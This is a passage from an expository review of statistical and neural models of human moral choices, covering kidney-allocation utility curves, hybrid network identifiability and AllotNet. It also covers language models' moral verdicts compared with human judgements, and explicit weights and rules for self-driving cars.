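Cousins and colleagues present these axioms as weaker than the classical ones, and note that weak transitivity doesn't assume a single utility by itself. But the three axioms together imply one, which rules out some plausible ways of deciding, such as picking whichever patient is ahead on more features. Suppose patient A scores 2, 1 and 0 on three features, B scores 1, 0 and 2, and C scores 0, 2 and 1. A is ahead of B on two features, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two. No single utility can reproduce that cycle. Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers who followed rules reported in the interviews, and their model predicted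 all of them better than logistic regression and a neural network did, except the one who counted features in this way.

The axioms also exclude people who respect the crossing signal when choosing between two men but ignore it when the alternative is a cat. As shown earlier, no difference of scores can represent this pattern. Moral Machine respondents seem to come close to this pattern.

The continuity axiom can't hold exactly in the kidney studies, because 81 possible patients can't produce every probability between 0 and 1. Weak transitivity also conflicts with complete certainty. If someone would always pick A over C and always pick B over C, those two probabilities can't determine how they would choose between A and B. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the model but doesn't prove that it fits. Cousins and colleagues accept that the axioms describe how a person would ideally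 decide, and that real choices sometimes break them.

### Separate models for 55 people

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on Boerstler and colleagues' kidney data, using 15 participants from the first study and 40 from the second. They fitted a separate model to each person and required every curve to either rise or fall throughout. They tried each feature as the context feature and kept the one that predicted best on a fifth of the training data. They also penalised large differences between a feature's curves in different contexts. The table shows average accuracy over 20 random splits, each using 70% of a person's answers for training and the rest for testing.

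| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Standard additive model with curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On the real choices, the two-stage model was at most one point better than logistic regression. The standard additive model also learned curves, but it predicted real choices worse than a straight-line model did. Requiring each curve to only rise or only fall probably helped the two-stage model by preventing it from fitting random fluctuations in the data.

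A weights model can miss a threshold without losing any accuracy, so the near-tie doesn't show that people weigh features linearly. Cross-entropy loss on held-out choices would test the curves better than accuracy does.

The simulated people provide clearer evidence because their rules are known. One of them gave a patient one point for having any dependents and a second point for having waited more than six years. The learned curves showed both jumps, which neither the logistic model nor the decision tree made easy to see.

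The most detailed example from a real person is participant P4. The curves suggest that P4 cared most about dependents and drinking, and hardly at all about past crimes. The first dependent mattered much more than the second, and extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed which features mattered most, but it did not show either of the last two patterns.

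The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the decision tree. These results only weakly support the finer details of the curves. If P4 gave a typical number of answers, each test set held about 115, so the lead over logistic regression is about two answers. Accuracy also varied by four or five points between splits. Cousins and colleagues fitted these particular curves with hinge loss, so the curves' heights help to predict which patient P4 would choose, but not how consistently P4 would choose that patient. Refitting the curves to answers from different days would show whether the same bends reappear. Cousins and colleagues say that they still need user studies to find out whether people understand and trust such models.

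### How smooth should the curves be?

Features with many possible values, such as years of life gained, need a rule for how the curve behaves between the observed points. In *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) learn such curves by gradient boosting. Each step finds the change to a single feature's curve that would most reduce the cross-entropy loss, and makes a small adjustment in that direction. Because each adjustment depends on only one feature, a reader can still plot each curve separately.

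The modeller decides in advance whether a curve may jump, must be continuous or must be smooth, and can require it to only rise or only fall. Salvadé and Hillel built nine kinds of choice model this way, with four types of curve, and tested them on data on how people travel. The curves had a lower loss on held-out data than straight lines in 35 of 36 comparisons. Smoother curves overfitted less than curves with jumps.

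Smooth curves could suit some parts of moral choices better than others. A curve for the number of people saved could show whether the fifth life adds as much as the second, and it makes sense to rule out sudden jumps there. But if someone treats six years of waiting as a cut-off, their utility jumps at that point, and a very smooth curve would turn the jump into a gradual slope.

### Weights that depend on the person

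Another option is to keep the straight lines but let their slopes vary between people. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, write the utility as

utility = g₁(s)x₁ + g₂(s)x₂ + …

where s is a list of the person's characteristics, such as age and income. A neural network or a collection of decision trees learns each function g. The functions themselves may be opaque, but they produce an ordinary list of weights for each person. An earlier model called TasteNet-MNL uses a neural network in the same way, according to *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026), which also describes hybrids that fix the direction of a feature's effect in advance.

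Unlike the hierarchical Bayesian model, this design doesn't assume that weights follow a normal distribution, and it can tailor its predictions to people who haven't answered any questions yet. It recovered individual weights in a simulation where they were known. But it gives the same weights to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. If age, income and country reveal little about someone's moral views, a few of their own answers could be much more informative.

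### How an added network can make the weights meaningless

A more flexible hybrid keeps the weighted sum and adds the output of a neural network:

utility = w·x + r(x)

The weights w are meant to be readable moral weights, and the network r is meant to correct for whatever their weighted sum misses. But r can also compute a weighted sum. Suppose a feature's true weight is 2. A model with a weight of 2 and no contribution from the network makes the same predictions, and so has the same cross-entropy loss, as one with a weight of 0.5 and a network that adds 1.5 per unit of the feature. The data therefore can't determine the weight. In the terms of *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023), the readable part is identified only if no truly different readable part could achieve the same loss.

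A simulation in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) shows how serious the problem can be. Simulated people chose between two options based on three features with fixed weights and an interaction between two other features. The modeller didn't know about the interaction. Each of the 100 runs had 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing. The table gives the average error in two of the estimated weights.

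| Model | Error in first weight | Error in second weight | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True formula | 6% | 14% | 77% |
| Plain weights model | 27% | 27% | 66% |
| Weights plus network, same inputs | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Weights plus network, separate inputs | 7% | 15% | 76% |

When the network received the same inputs as the weighted sum, the hybrid predicted well, but its weights were much worse than the plain model's. Someone who checked only the hybrid's predictive accuracy would have no reason to suspect its weights.

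Giving the two parts separate inputs solved the problem. The three simple features went only into the weighted sum and the other two only into the network. Without access to the simple features, the network couldn't take over their weights, and it learned the interaction. The errors grew again when an input to the network was strongly correlated with a feature in the sum. Up to a correlation of 0.4, the hybrid was nearly as good as the true formula, but above 0.8 it lost its advantage over the plain models. A very large network also distorted the weights by overfitting.

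Separate inputs are harder to arrange for moral dilemmas because most of the interesting interactions involve features whose weights people want to read, such as age and crossing illegally. If those features go only into the sum, the network can't learn how they interact. Giving the network only facts about the respondent wouldn't help much either. A respondent's age is the same whichever group they save, so anything it adds to both utilities cancels out. Their age could help predict whether they are reluctant to swerve, but not whom they would save.

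Orthogonalisation allows the two parts to share inputs. It finds the weighted sum that best matches the network's output across the dataset, subtracts that sum from the network and adds it to the readable part. In the example, it would move the 1.5 back and restore the weight of 2. Doing this after training doesn't change the predictions, because the total stays the same. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that orthogonalisation makes the linear part identifiable. In a demonstration from *deepregression* (2021), the corrected model could recover a true effect of 2 from 1,000 simulated points, even though a network had the same input. In an example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the network had captured almost all of the linear signal before the correction.

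This determines the weight, but the weight may not describe how anyone judges. For the person with the threshold, the readable part would still be a single weight that depends on the mix of patients, and the network would represent the bend. A reader would have to examine the network to find the threshold, whereas a learned curve would show it directly.

### AllotNet

AllotNet combines a small correcting network with weights that depend on the person. Nowak designed it for Allot, an online study in which people decide who should receive humanitarian aid when there isn't enough for everyone. Each participant works through 27 dilemmas. Each option has fifteen features, including its scores on seven ethical criteria and the kind of person who would benefit.

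The model contains eight sets of 15 moral weights. A small network called a gate reads information about the participant, such as their language, country, assigned role and typical decision time, and outputs eight shares that add up to 1. The utility of an option with features x is

utility = g₁(B₁·x) + … + g₈(B₈·x) + 0.3 × r(x, c)

Each B is a set of moral weights, and each g is the share the gate gives that set. If the gate gave a 70% share to a set with a weight of 2.0 for some criterion and a 30% share to a set with a weight of 0.5, the participant's weight for that criterion would be 1.55. The correcting network r takes the option's features and a summary c of the participant's information. The part of AllotNet that predicts choices has 10,873 fitted numbers, but a reader can start with the 120 moral weights to see how it weighs the moral criteria.

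Nowak uses several sets of weights because a single set fitted to people who disagree can end up ranking options by Borda count. The gate solves this only if the participant's information reveals which set applies, because AllotNet averages the weights before it calculates a probability. In the earlier example, 80% of people have a weight of −1 and 20% have +5. Suppose that nothing about the participants distinguishes the two groups. If the gate used the true group sizes as shares, everyone would get a weight of 0.2, and AllotNet would predict that 55% choose the option with the feature, although only 41% do. To fit the 41%, the gate would have to give the minority's weight a share of about 11%, so someone who read the shares as group sizes would think the minority was about half its real size.

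To keep the correcting network from taking over the weights, Nowak adds penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.00003 × ‖B‖² + 0.001 × ‖R‖² + 0.01 × Σ ḡ ln ḡ

Here ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared moral weights and ‖R‖² is the same sum for the correcting network's multipliers. The last term is lowest when the eight sets have equal average shares, which discourages the gate from sending everybody to one set.

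As a simplified example of how the first two penalties work, suppose a feature needs a total effect of 2, and the moral weight and the network can each supply part of it with a single number. If the moral weight supplies w, the penalty is 0.00003w² + 0.001(2 − w)². This is lowest when w is 1.94, so the moral weight supplies 97% of the effect. The factor of 0.3 in the utility also favours the moral weight. Alone it would have little effect, because the network could compensate with larger parameters, but the penalty discourages this.

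The order of training helps too. AllotNet first trained for six passes through the data, with the correcting network switched off for the first two, so the moral weights explained as much as they could before the network contributed.

Neither measure guarantees the right weights. If the penalty is too weak, the network can still absorb part of a simple effect. If it is too strong, the network can't learn real interactions, and fitting the moral weights to compensate distorts them, as with the 27% errors in the simulation above. Training the weights first has the same drawback, because they start from values that ignore the interactions. One useful check is to remove the network after training and see how much worse the predictions get. The compact version of AllotNet that Nowak built for ordinary computers leaves the network out, so it uses the moral weights without the network's correction.

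### Recovering values that were planted

Nobody knows the true moral weights of real people, so Nowak tested AllotNet on a simulated population whose weights were known. The population had eight hidden groups, each with its own weights for the seven criteria. It produced 5.6 million sessions and 104 million responses, of which 98 million were usable choices.

AllotNet correctly ranked the seven criteria for the population as a whole, and its average weights were nearly proportional to the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). It also recovered much of the division into groups. Labelling each of AllotNet's eight sets with its most common hidden group gives 83.5% of sessions the right label. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.671. The model predicted 70.6% of choices, and Nowak attributes the rest to the randomness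 built into the simulation.

All sixteen of Nowak's planned checks passed, but Nowak describes two as weaker than their titles suggest. One was meant to show that certain sessions give better estimates of the weights than others, but it would have passed even if those sessions had given slightly worse ones, and the actual difference was negligible. The other measured the share of simulated sessions that reached the end, which fell within the permitted range but missed the design target. A third check passed even though AllotNet exaggerated a planted difference between cultures.

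The test was also easy in that the simulated people matched AllotNet's structure. They belonged to eight groups and valued options by a weighted sum, and AllotNet has eight weighted sums. Nowak acknowledges that the results don't show what would happen with preferences of another form. The results are good evidence that the moral weights can stay intact alongside a restrained network when the network has little to correct, but they don't show that it would learn a real interaction without distorting the weights.

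The simulation also made the gate's task easier. It gave each group its own habits, such as how often its members skipped questions or answered carefully, and the gate's inputs include the share of skipped questions and the time taken. Real people with different values may not differ so clearly in how they use a website.

Nowak has not trained AllotNet on any real choices. Twelve people tried the study before its launch and gave 206 responses, which Nowak excluded as test data. Outsiders can inspect AllotNet's design, but the names of the seven criteria and the recovered weights will remain unpublished until August 2030, because participants who knew how the study scored their answers might answer differently.

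The real study will probably be too small for the correcting network. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that a neural choice model needs at least 50 observations per parameter. The network has 2,353 parameters, so it would need about 118,000 choices, or more than 4,000 complete sessions. Nowak expects only several thousand choices from each subgroup of participants, and has committed to comparing AllotNet with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which can work with far fewer choices than the network.

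## What changes when dilemmas are written in ordinary language?

All the models so far, including AllotNet, start from features that somebody chose in advance, but a dilemma written in ordinary language doesn't come with a list of relevant features. Suppose someone at the back of a queue for a concert toilet is about to be sick and goes straight to the front. Most readers can work out which facts matter, such as how urgent the need is and how long the others will have to wait.

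A language model can read a written dilemma and give a verdict, which makes it a direct network with words as its input. Or it can turn the dilemma into a short list of numbers that a small, interpretable model then weighs.

### From text straight to a verdict

The ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, includes a task that trains one language model to score both scenarios in a pair. The scenarios are short, and each pair is ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Training uses the cross-entropy loss on the difference between the two scores. The model works from the text instead of a list of features, so a score can depend on anything in the text. But the scores measure pleasantness, so the model could rate a theft above a rescue if the theft was more comfortable for the person doing it.

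Delphi, released in 2021, gives moral verdicts in words. Its developers trained it on about 1.75 million human judgements. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi handled small changes in context better than the models in the ETHICS study did.

Language models were still sensitive to wording. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites experiments from 2022 in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. They also found that models could outscore people on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. A model that takes scenario parameters as input avoids the wording problem, because the parameters stay the same however the dilemma is worded.

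### The model's own verdict, or a prediction about people?

Researchers now usually prompt a general-purpose language model instead of training one for the task, and the answer depends on what kind of judgement they ask for. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The stories vary in how serious the crime is and how close the witness is to the culprit, from stranger to family member. Six models answered three questions about each story: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

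On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what was right or what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. In one story, a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, but predicted that people wouldn't do it because of loyalty. Using the model's verdict to predict human behaviour would often give the wrong answer.

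There is weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Four annotators judged 80 of the stories, and the models' predictions differed from their answers by 23 percentage points on average. But the annotators decided whether the crime should be reported, which is closer to the question of what is right than to the question of what people do.

### Agreement with the Moral Machine grows slowly with size

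*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares models' own verdicts with the public's. It covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and summarises each one's choices in nine numbers, one for each Moral Machine factor. Each number is the average change in the probability of sparing a group when that factor changes, for example from elderly to young. If 75% of choices between young and elderly groups favour the young, the number for age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The distance between a model and the public is

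D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

where each m is the model's number for a factor and each h is the public's. The fitted relation between this distance and the number of parameters, S, is

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size explains half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models typically differ from the trend by about as much as the effect of a tenfold change in size.

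The paper's simplest mixed-effects model implies a distance from the public of about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. If all nine factors contributed equally, a distance of 0.7 would mean an error of about 24 percentage points on each, so even the largest models differed noticeably from the public.

Models that reasoned at length before answering came closer, but mainly when they were small. The fitted reduction in distance is about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 9% at 100 billion and zero at 1,000 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. The sizes of the proprietary models are also estimates made by outsiders.

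The distance doesn't show whether a model gives a factor too much or too little weight. If the public's number for age is 0.5, a model at 0.1 and a model at 0.9 are equally far from it, though the first nearly ignores age and the second nearly always spares the young. A model that always made the majority's choice would have the highest possible accuracy, but if most people favoured the young in every age dilemma, its number for age would be 1, even with the public's at 0.5.

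### More extreme than people

Language models tend to give more extreme answers than people do. An earlier Moral Machine study by Takemoto, who also wrote the scaling paper, found that larger models came close to the public's overall preferences but expressed them almost deterministically, while people's answers were more graded (cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*). *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found a similar pattern with statements about utilitarian ethics. Most models were more strongly opposed than the public to harming some people to help others, and more strongly in favour of helping everyone impartially. Larger models were closer to the public.

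*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models reproduce human disagreement over 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Because models may have seen the forum in training, the researchers had each post rewritten and kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts on average. The researchers asked each model for the same number and compared the share of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable.

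The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, because they often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Some of this error is due to chance, since with 32 verdicts from people and 32 from the model, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would be off by about 10 points on an evenly split dilemma. But always predicting 50% would have been much more accurate on these dilemmas than the GPT models were.

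Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender didn't help. Pooling verdicts from several models reduced the average error across all the dilemmas to 22 points, from 25 for the GPT models. Repeated verdicts show how much a model's answers vary, which may not match how much people disagree. Asking a model what share of forum members would accept the behaviour would test its predictions more directly.

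A model can also match people's verdicts on a dilemma but react differently from them when the details change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added a clearer benefit, a vivid description of suffering, or a personal tie, such as making the hostages the reader's family. All three additions made both people and models more willing to break the rule. People's willingness rose most with the personal tie (12 points) and least with the clearer benefit (8 points), while the benefit had the largest effect on most of the 22 models.

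Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift on the same scenarios as people did. This result is tentative because the human survey had only 132 participants and 20 scenarios. If the participants were divided evenly among the four versions, each version had about 33 participants, and chance could move the measured shift for a scenario by 12 points. Even a model that reacted exactly as people do would therefore correlate imperfectly with the measured shifts.

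### Using a language model only to read

In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) used GPT-4 to extract features from a story and an interpretable model to weigh them. They tested this on 148 stories about breaking a rule, including the one about the concert toilet. In others, a stranger pays a man called Hank to damage the house of Hank's neighbour, or a child breaks a summer camp's ban on cannonballing into the pool. Many people judged each story, so the data include the share who found the action acceptable.

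The three methods differ in how much they rely on existing psychology:

- **Method 1.** GPT-4 reads all the stories about one rule, lists the features that matter and rates each story on them. A linear regression then learns a weight for each feature.
- **Method 2.** The features come from earlier psychological studies. GPT-4 supplies the ratings and a regression learns the weights.
- **Method 3.** The features again come from the earlier studies, but the ratings go into the psychologists' own models. The pool stories had no such model, so they still use a regression.

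For the stories about Hank, the psychologists' model is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × damage)))

where the offer is what the stranger pays and the damage is the cost of repairing it. This is a weights model with two features. Each dollar offered adds γ to the log-odds, and each dollar of damage subtracts γβ.

| Model | Accuracy | Average error in predicted share | Cross-entropy loss |
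| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 29 points | 3.92 |
| Method 1 | 83.3% | 10 points | 0.57 |
| Method 2 | 84.1% | 10 points | 0.55 |
| Method 3 | 84.1% | 11 points | 0.56 |
| Psychologists' models with people's own ratings | 88.1% | 8 points | 0.54 |

The mixed methods predict the majority's side correctly no more often than GPT-4 does, but they predict the size of the majority much better. Predicting 50% for every story would give a loss of 0.69, so GPT-4's loss of 3.92 means its predictions were often close to 0% or 100% and far from how people actually divided.

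The comparison favours the mixed methods because their regressions learned from people's judgements of these stories, whereas GPT-4 alone did not. Kwon and colleagues also don't describe a held-out test, so overfitting may explain some of the improvement. A fairer comparison would use the same human judgements to rescale GPT-4's verdicts, then test every method on new stories.

The queue-jumping model used in Method 3 provides better evidence for the readable part. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) gave the model the location and the reason for pushing in, both coded in advance. It first estimates how pushing in would affect the people involved, then predicts whether a participant would allow it. It correctly predicted 78.7% of held-out answers, the same as XGBoost, a powerful but much less readable collection of decision trees.

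### COMETH

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) instead use a system called COMETH, which sorts stories by how people judged them before it looks for features. They wrote 300 one-sentence stories, fifty for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The 101 participants each judged about fifty stories, choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each story has about 17 judgements.

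In one story, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. COMETH processes it in four steps:

1. A language model reduces the story to its main action, such as "shoots stranger", and a clustering procedure groups it with other stories about the same action.
2. A second procedure divides each group into moral contexts, which are sets of stories that drew a similar mix of judgements. Of the farmer's judges, 59% chose support, 24% neutral and 18% blame, so the story joins a context where support is the most common answer.
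3. A language model reads the stories in each context and lists five short features that set them apart, such as "late at night". It then marks every story for the presence or absence of every feature.
4. A small model learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to predict which context a story belongs to. The context's most common judgement becomes the prediction.

For the farmer, the published scores convert to probabilities of 38% for the correct context and 28% for the next most likely. The feature weights measure how much a feature helps to identify a context, not how much it counts for or against an action, so they are not moral weights. To tell whether a feature favours blame, a reader also has to look at how people judged the stories in that context.

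Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matches the most common human judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models prompted for a verdict. The 30% is low partly because of formatting failures. Llama and Mistral, the two smaller models, often failed to answer with one of the three permitted words, and the average is near 30% only if those failures count as wrong. Qwen, the largest model, always used the right format, so its results give a cleaner comparison. The table averages Qwen's results over the different prompts.

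| Action | Qwen's own verdict | COMETH with Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **59%** |

COMETH gains 14 points on average but does worse on three of the six actions. It also learns from the participants' judgements, while Qwen is prompted for its own view and given no examples. The comparison also lacks a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each action. If people supported killing to protect in most of the fifty stories, a model that always answered "support" would score well on that action.

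The contexts may be unreliable. A story starts a new context if its judgements differ too much from those of every existing context. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold for this difference using simulated stories with 1,000 judgements each. With only 17 judgements, roughly one story in eight would exceed the threshold by chance when compared with its true context.

### Can the extracted features be trusted?

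Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings can be too accurate, because it estimated the cost of repairing Hank's damage precisely while people often overestimated it. Suppose the offer is $1,000, the true repair cost is $300 and people imagine $600. With invented values of 1.5 for β and 0.002 for γ, the model predicts that 75% of people would accept the action if it uses the true cost, but 55% if it uses the imagined cost. The model needs the facts as people see them to predict their judgements. The higher accuracy with people's own ratings, 88.1% compared with 84.1%, fits this explanation.

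If everyone overestimated every repair cost twofold, a regression could correct for it by doubling the weight on damage, but it couldn't correct errors that vary from story to story. In a second experiment, people judged whether a fisherman may use a powerful new hook that would wipe out the fish if everyone used it. GPT-4 calculated the consequences exactly as the experimenters had, but people expected things to get worse even before the number of users reached the harmful level. When the psychologists' model used GPT-4's estimates, its predictions of the share of people who found the hook acceptable were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 6 when it used people's estimates. GPT-4's direct verdicts were off by 44 points.

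Some of the features COMETH assigns to a story don't appear in the text. In the published example, it marks eight features as present in "A father steals food to feed his starving children." "Food for family" and "urgent need" are reasonable, but the other six include "snacks from cafeteria", "fruit from stall" and "winter essentials". COMETH also marks the farmer's story "armed attacker", although nothing in the story suggests that the stranger was armed. Unless that label refers to the farmer, COMETH predicted the right judgement partly from an invented fact, and its explanation would mislead anyone who hadn't read the story.

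The language model also seems to have written the features after seeing all the stories, sorted by how people judged them. When learning the weights, Morlat and colleagues held out two stories at a time, but those stories could still have influenced the list of features. A stricter test would also withhold them from the language model when it writes the features.

Features written by people aren't necessarily better than extracted ones. The average was also 59% when Morlat and colleagues used the features they had in mind while writing the stories. Their features did much better on illegal protest (94%) and much worse on killing to protect (44%). Learning the weights made a bigger difference, since the average fell to about 27% without it. Researchers who use extracted features could have people check a sample against the text, then measure how much correcting the mistakes changes the predictions.

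### Do moral scores still add up?

Even a weights model with perfect features assumes that their contributions can be added together. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the verdicts of ten language models. They had each model compare people described by a single act, such as returning a lost wallet, and choose the morally better one. From these choices they gave each of 229 acts an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. They then had the models compare people described by two acts each, and rated 160 pairs of acts in the same way.

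An Elo rating is a utility on a different scale. An option rated d points above another is chosen over it with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is the logistic function with rescaled inputs. If moral judgement is additive, the rating of a person with two acts should be predictable from the sum of the two acts' ratings.

Adding the scores of two acts mostly predicts how people rate someone described by both, with the sum explaining 73% of the variation in ratings. But this is weak evidence for addition, because almost any rule that counts both acts would fit well. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of people whose acts had nearly the same total. The first kind had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, like someone who ran into a burning building to save a stranger but once punched a friend in an argument, and the second had two minor virtues.

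All ten models rated the first kind higher, by 35 points on average. A lead of that size means being chosen 55% of the time instead of 50%, so the departure from addition is real but modest. The departure remained when the researchers used people's ratings of how extreme each act was, and when they allowed for a curved relation between the sum and the overall rating. A weights model could represent much of it with one extra feature for extreme acts.

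Such a feature might not help to predict people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people about five comparisons of this kind. All ten models favoured the same person in each comparison, but the participants agreed with the models only 62% of the time (95% interval 49% to 76%). In comparisons where one person's acts had a much higher total, they agreed with the models 91% of the time.

Two acts are also too few to distinguish adding from averaging. Suppose someone has saved a stranger from a fire and we learn that they also returned a lost wallet. The second act raises their total score but lowers their average, because it is less impressive. Longer stories contain many such minor details, so the choice between the two rules could matter more there.

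## What do explicit weights allow, and can they be recovered from a network?

A designer who finds that a weights model favours the young can look up the moral weight responsible, argue about it, change it or remove it. A direct network that favours the young has no such weight, so it is much harder to know what to change.

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people drive a virtual car towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals and people. The researchers fitted a weights model to these choices, with one moral weight for each obstacle, which they call its value of life. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the model predicted 91.6% of held-out choices. Many of those choices were easy, since a model that used only each obstacle's category,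 such as human or animal, predicted 91.2%.

A boy's value was 2.76 and a man's was 2.12. The model uses the difference of 0.64 to predict that 65.5% of people would save the boy. Anyone who objects to favouring the boy can point to that 0.64 and ask the designers to justify it. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that this simplicity could make the public trust such models more than neural networks.

Keeling (2017), in a *Commentary* on the study, objects that facts about how people behave in a crash don't settle how cars ought to behave. Unlike drivers, the people who program cars don't have to make snap judgements under pressure, and Keeling thinks they should start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in their *Response*, deny that they want cars to copy people uncritically. They argue that because the parameters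 are readable, designers can change the values, exclude particular factors and put rules above the model to make it comply with the law or with a moral theory.

That is a good answer to the charge of copying, but it leaves Keeling's main question open, because a designer can't learn from people's choices which weights to keep. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that philosophers haven't agreed on a theory either, and that the familiar theories have their own problems. For example, a car following utilitarianism could steer towards a cyclist because the cyclist is wearing a helmet.

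### Putting a rule above the weights

German regulators have already written rules of this kind. The German Ethics Commission's guidelines, which forbid distinctions based on age, also require cars to sacrifice animals and property to save people, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans*. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which followed in 2021, requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, criticises it for not regulating moral dilemmas comprehensively. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, states that cars may not put one human life before another because of personal characteristics, but that the law doesn't expressly prohibit quantitative assessments. A car might therefore be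 allowed to count lives, though not to rank them by age.

A moral weight can't guarantee that people come before animals. If a person has a weight of 1.0 and a dog 0.3, four dogs outweigh one person. Doubling the person's weight only raises the number needed to seven. A rule would put people first for any number of dogs if it discarded every option that kills a person when another option kills only animals.

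Sütfeld and colleagues say that readable parameters make such rules possible, but this rule needs only the scenario parameters, so a designer could also use it to override a network. The advantage of explicit weights is that the designer can also see how the model will decide when the rule doesn't apply.

### Removing age from a model

The two ways to remove a factor from a weights model give different results. Suppose people choose between two kidney patients, one younger than the other. In 80% of comparisons the younger patient would gain more years of life from the transplant, and in the rest the older patient would. Being younger adds 1.0 to the log-odds of being chosen, and gaining more years adds 0.5. A designer who wants to ignore age can delete its weight from the fitted model, or fit a new model without information about age.

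| | Original model | Age weight deleted | Refitted without age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for being younger | 1.0 | – | – |
| Weight for gaining more years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Chance of choosing the younger patient, who gains more years | 82% | 62% | 73% |
| Chance of choosing the younger patient, who gains fewer years | 62% | 38% | 27% |
| Chance of choosing the younger patient, overall | 78% | 57% | 64% |

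Refitting nearly doubles the weight for years gained, because that feature now stands in for age. This can change who gets the kidney. Suppose having a child adds 0.8 in the original model and is unrelated to the other two features. If the designer only deletes the age weight, having a child still counts for more than the extra years (0.8 against 0.5). If the designer refits the model, the weight for having a child falls to about 0.7, and the extra years count for more.

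Deleting the weight on age is the better choice for a designer who wants age to stop counting and everything else to count as much as it did for the people surveyed. This method requires data on age, because otherwise the fitting procedure can't separate the effect of age from the effect of extra years of life. Refitting the model without age predicts people's choices better than deletion does. Neither method gives younger and older patients equal chances, since the younger patient usually gains more years. Whether favouring younger patients for that reason is legitimate or still amounts to age discrimination is a moral and legal question.

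Removing a factor such as age can mean changing several weights. Kim and colleagues' features include young, old and infancy, so deleting only "young" could leave a preference for babies. Agrawal and colleagues' 22-weight model has no weight for age. To remove age from it, a designer would have to give boys, men and elderly men the same weight, and do the same for girls and women. A designer could get a similar effect from a network by changing only its inputs, entering every boy and elderly man as a man. But it would then be hard to tell how much other inputs still acted as proxies for age.

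### Opening a small network

Goel and colleagues built a network small enough to examine in detail. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and has about 104,000 parameters. It processes a dilemma in four steps:

1. Each outcome has 23 entries, so the dilemma becomes 46 tokens. A token is a list of 64 numbers, of which 32 represent the kind of character, 16 how many there are and 16 which side they are on.
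2. The network adds one more token, which starts out the same for every dilemma and collects information from the others.
3. The tokens pass through two layers. In each layer, two attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of 256 units then processes each token separately.
4. A small final network converts the collecting token into the log-odds of preferring one outcome.

A version with three layers and four heads per layer was slightly more accurate (77.5% against 77.1%), but Goel and colleagues chose the smaller model because it was easier to study.

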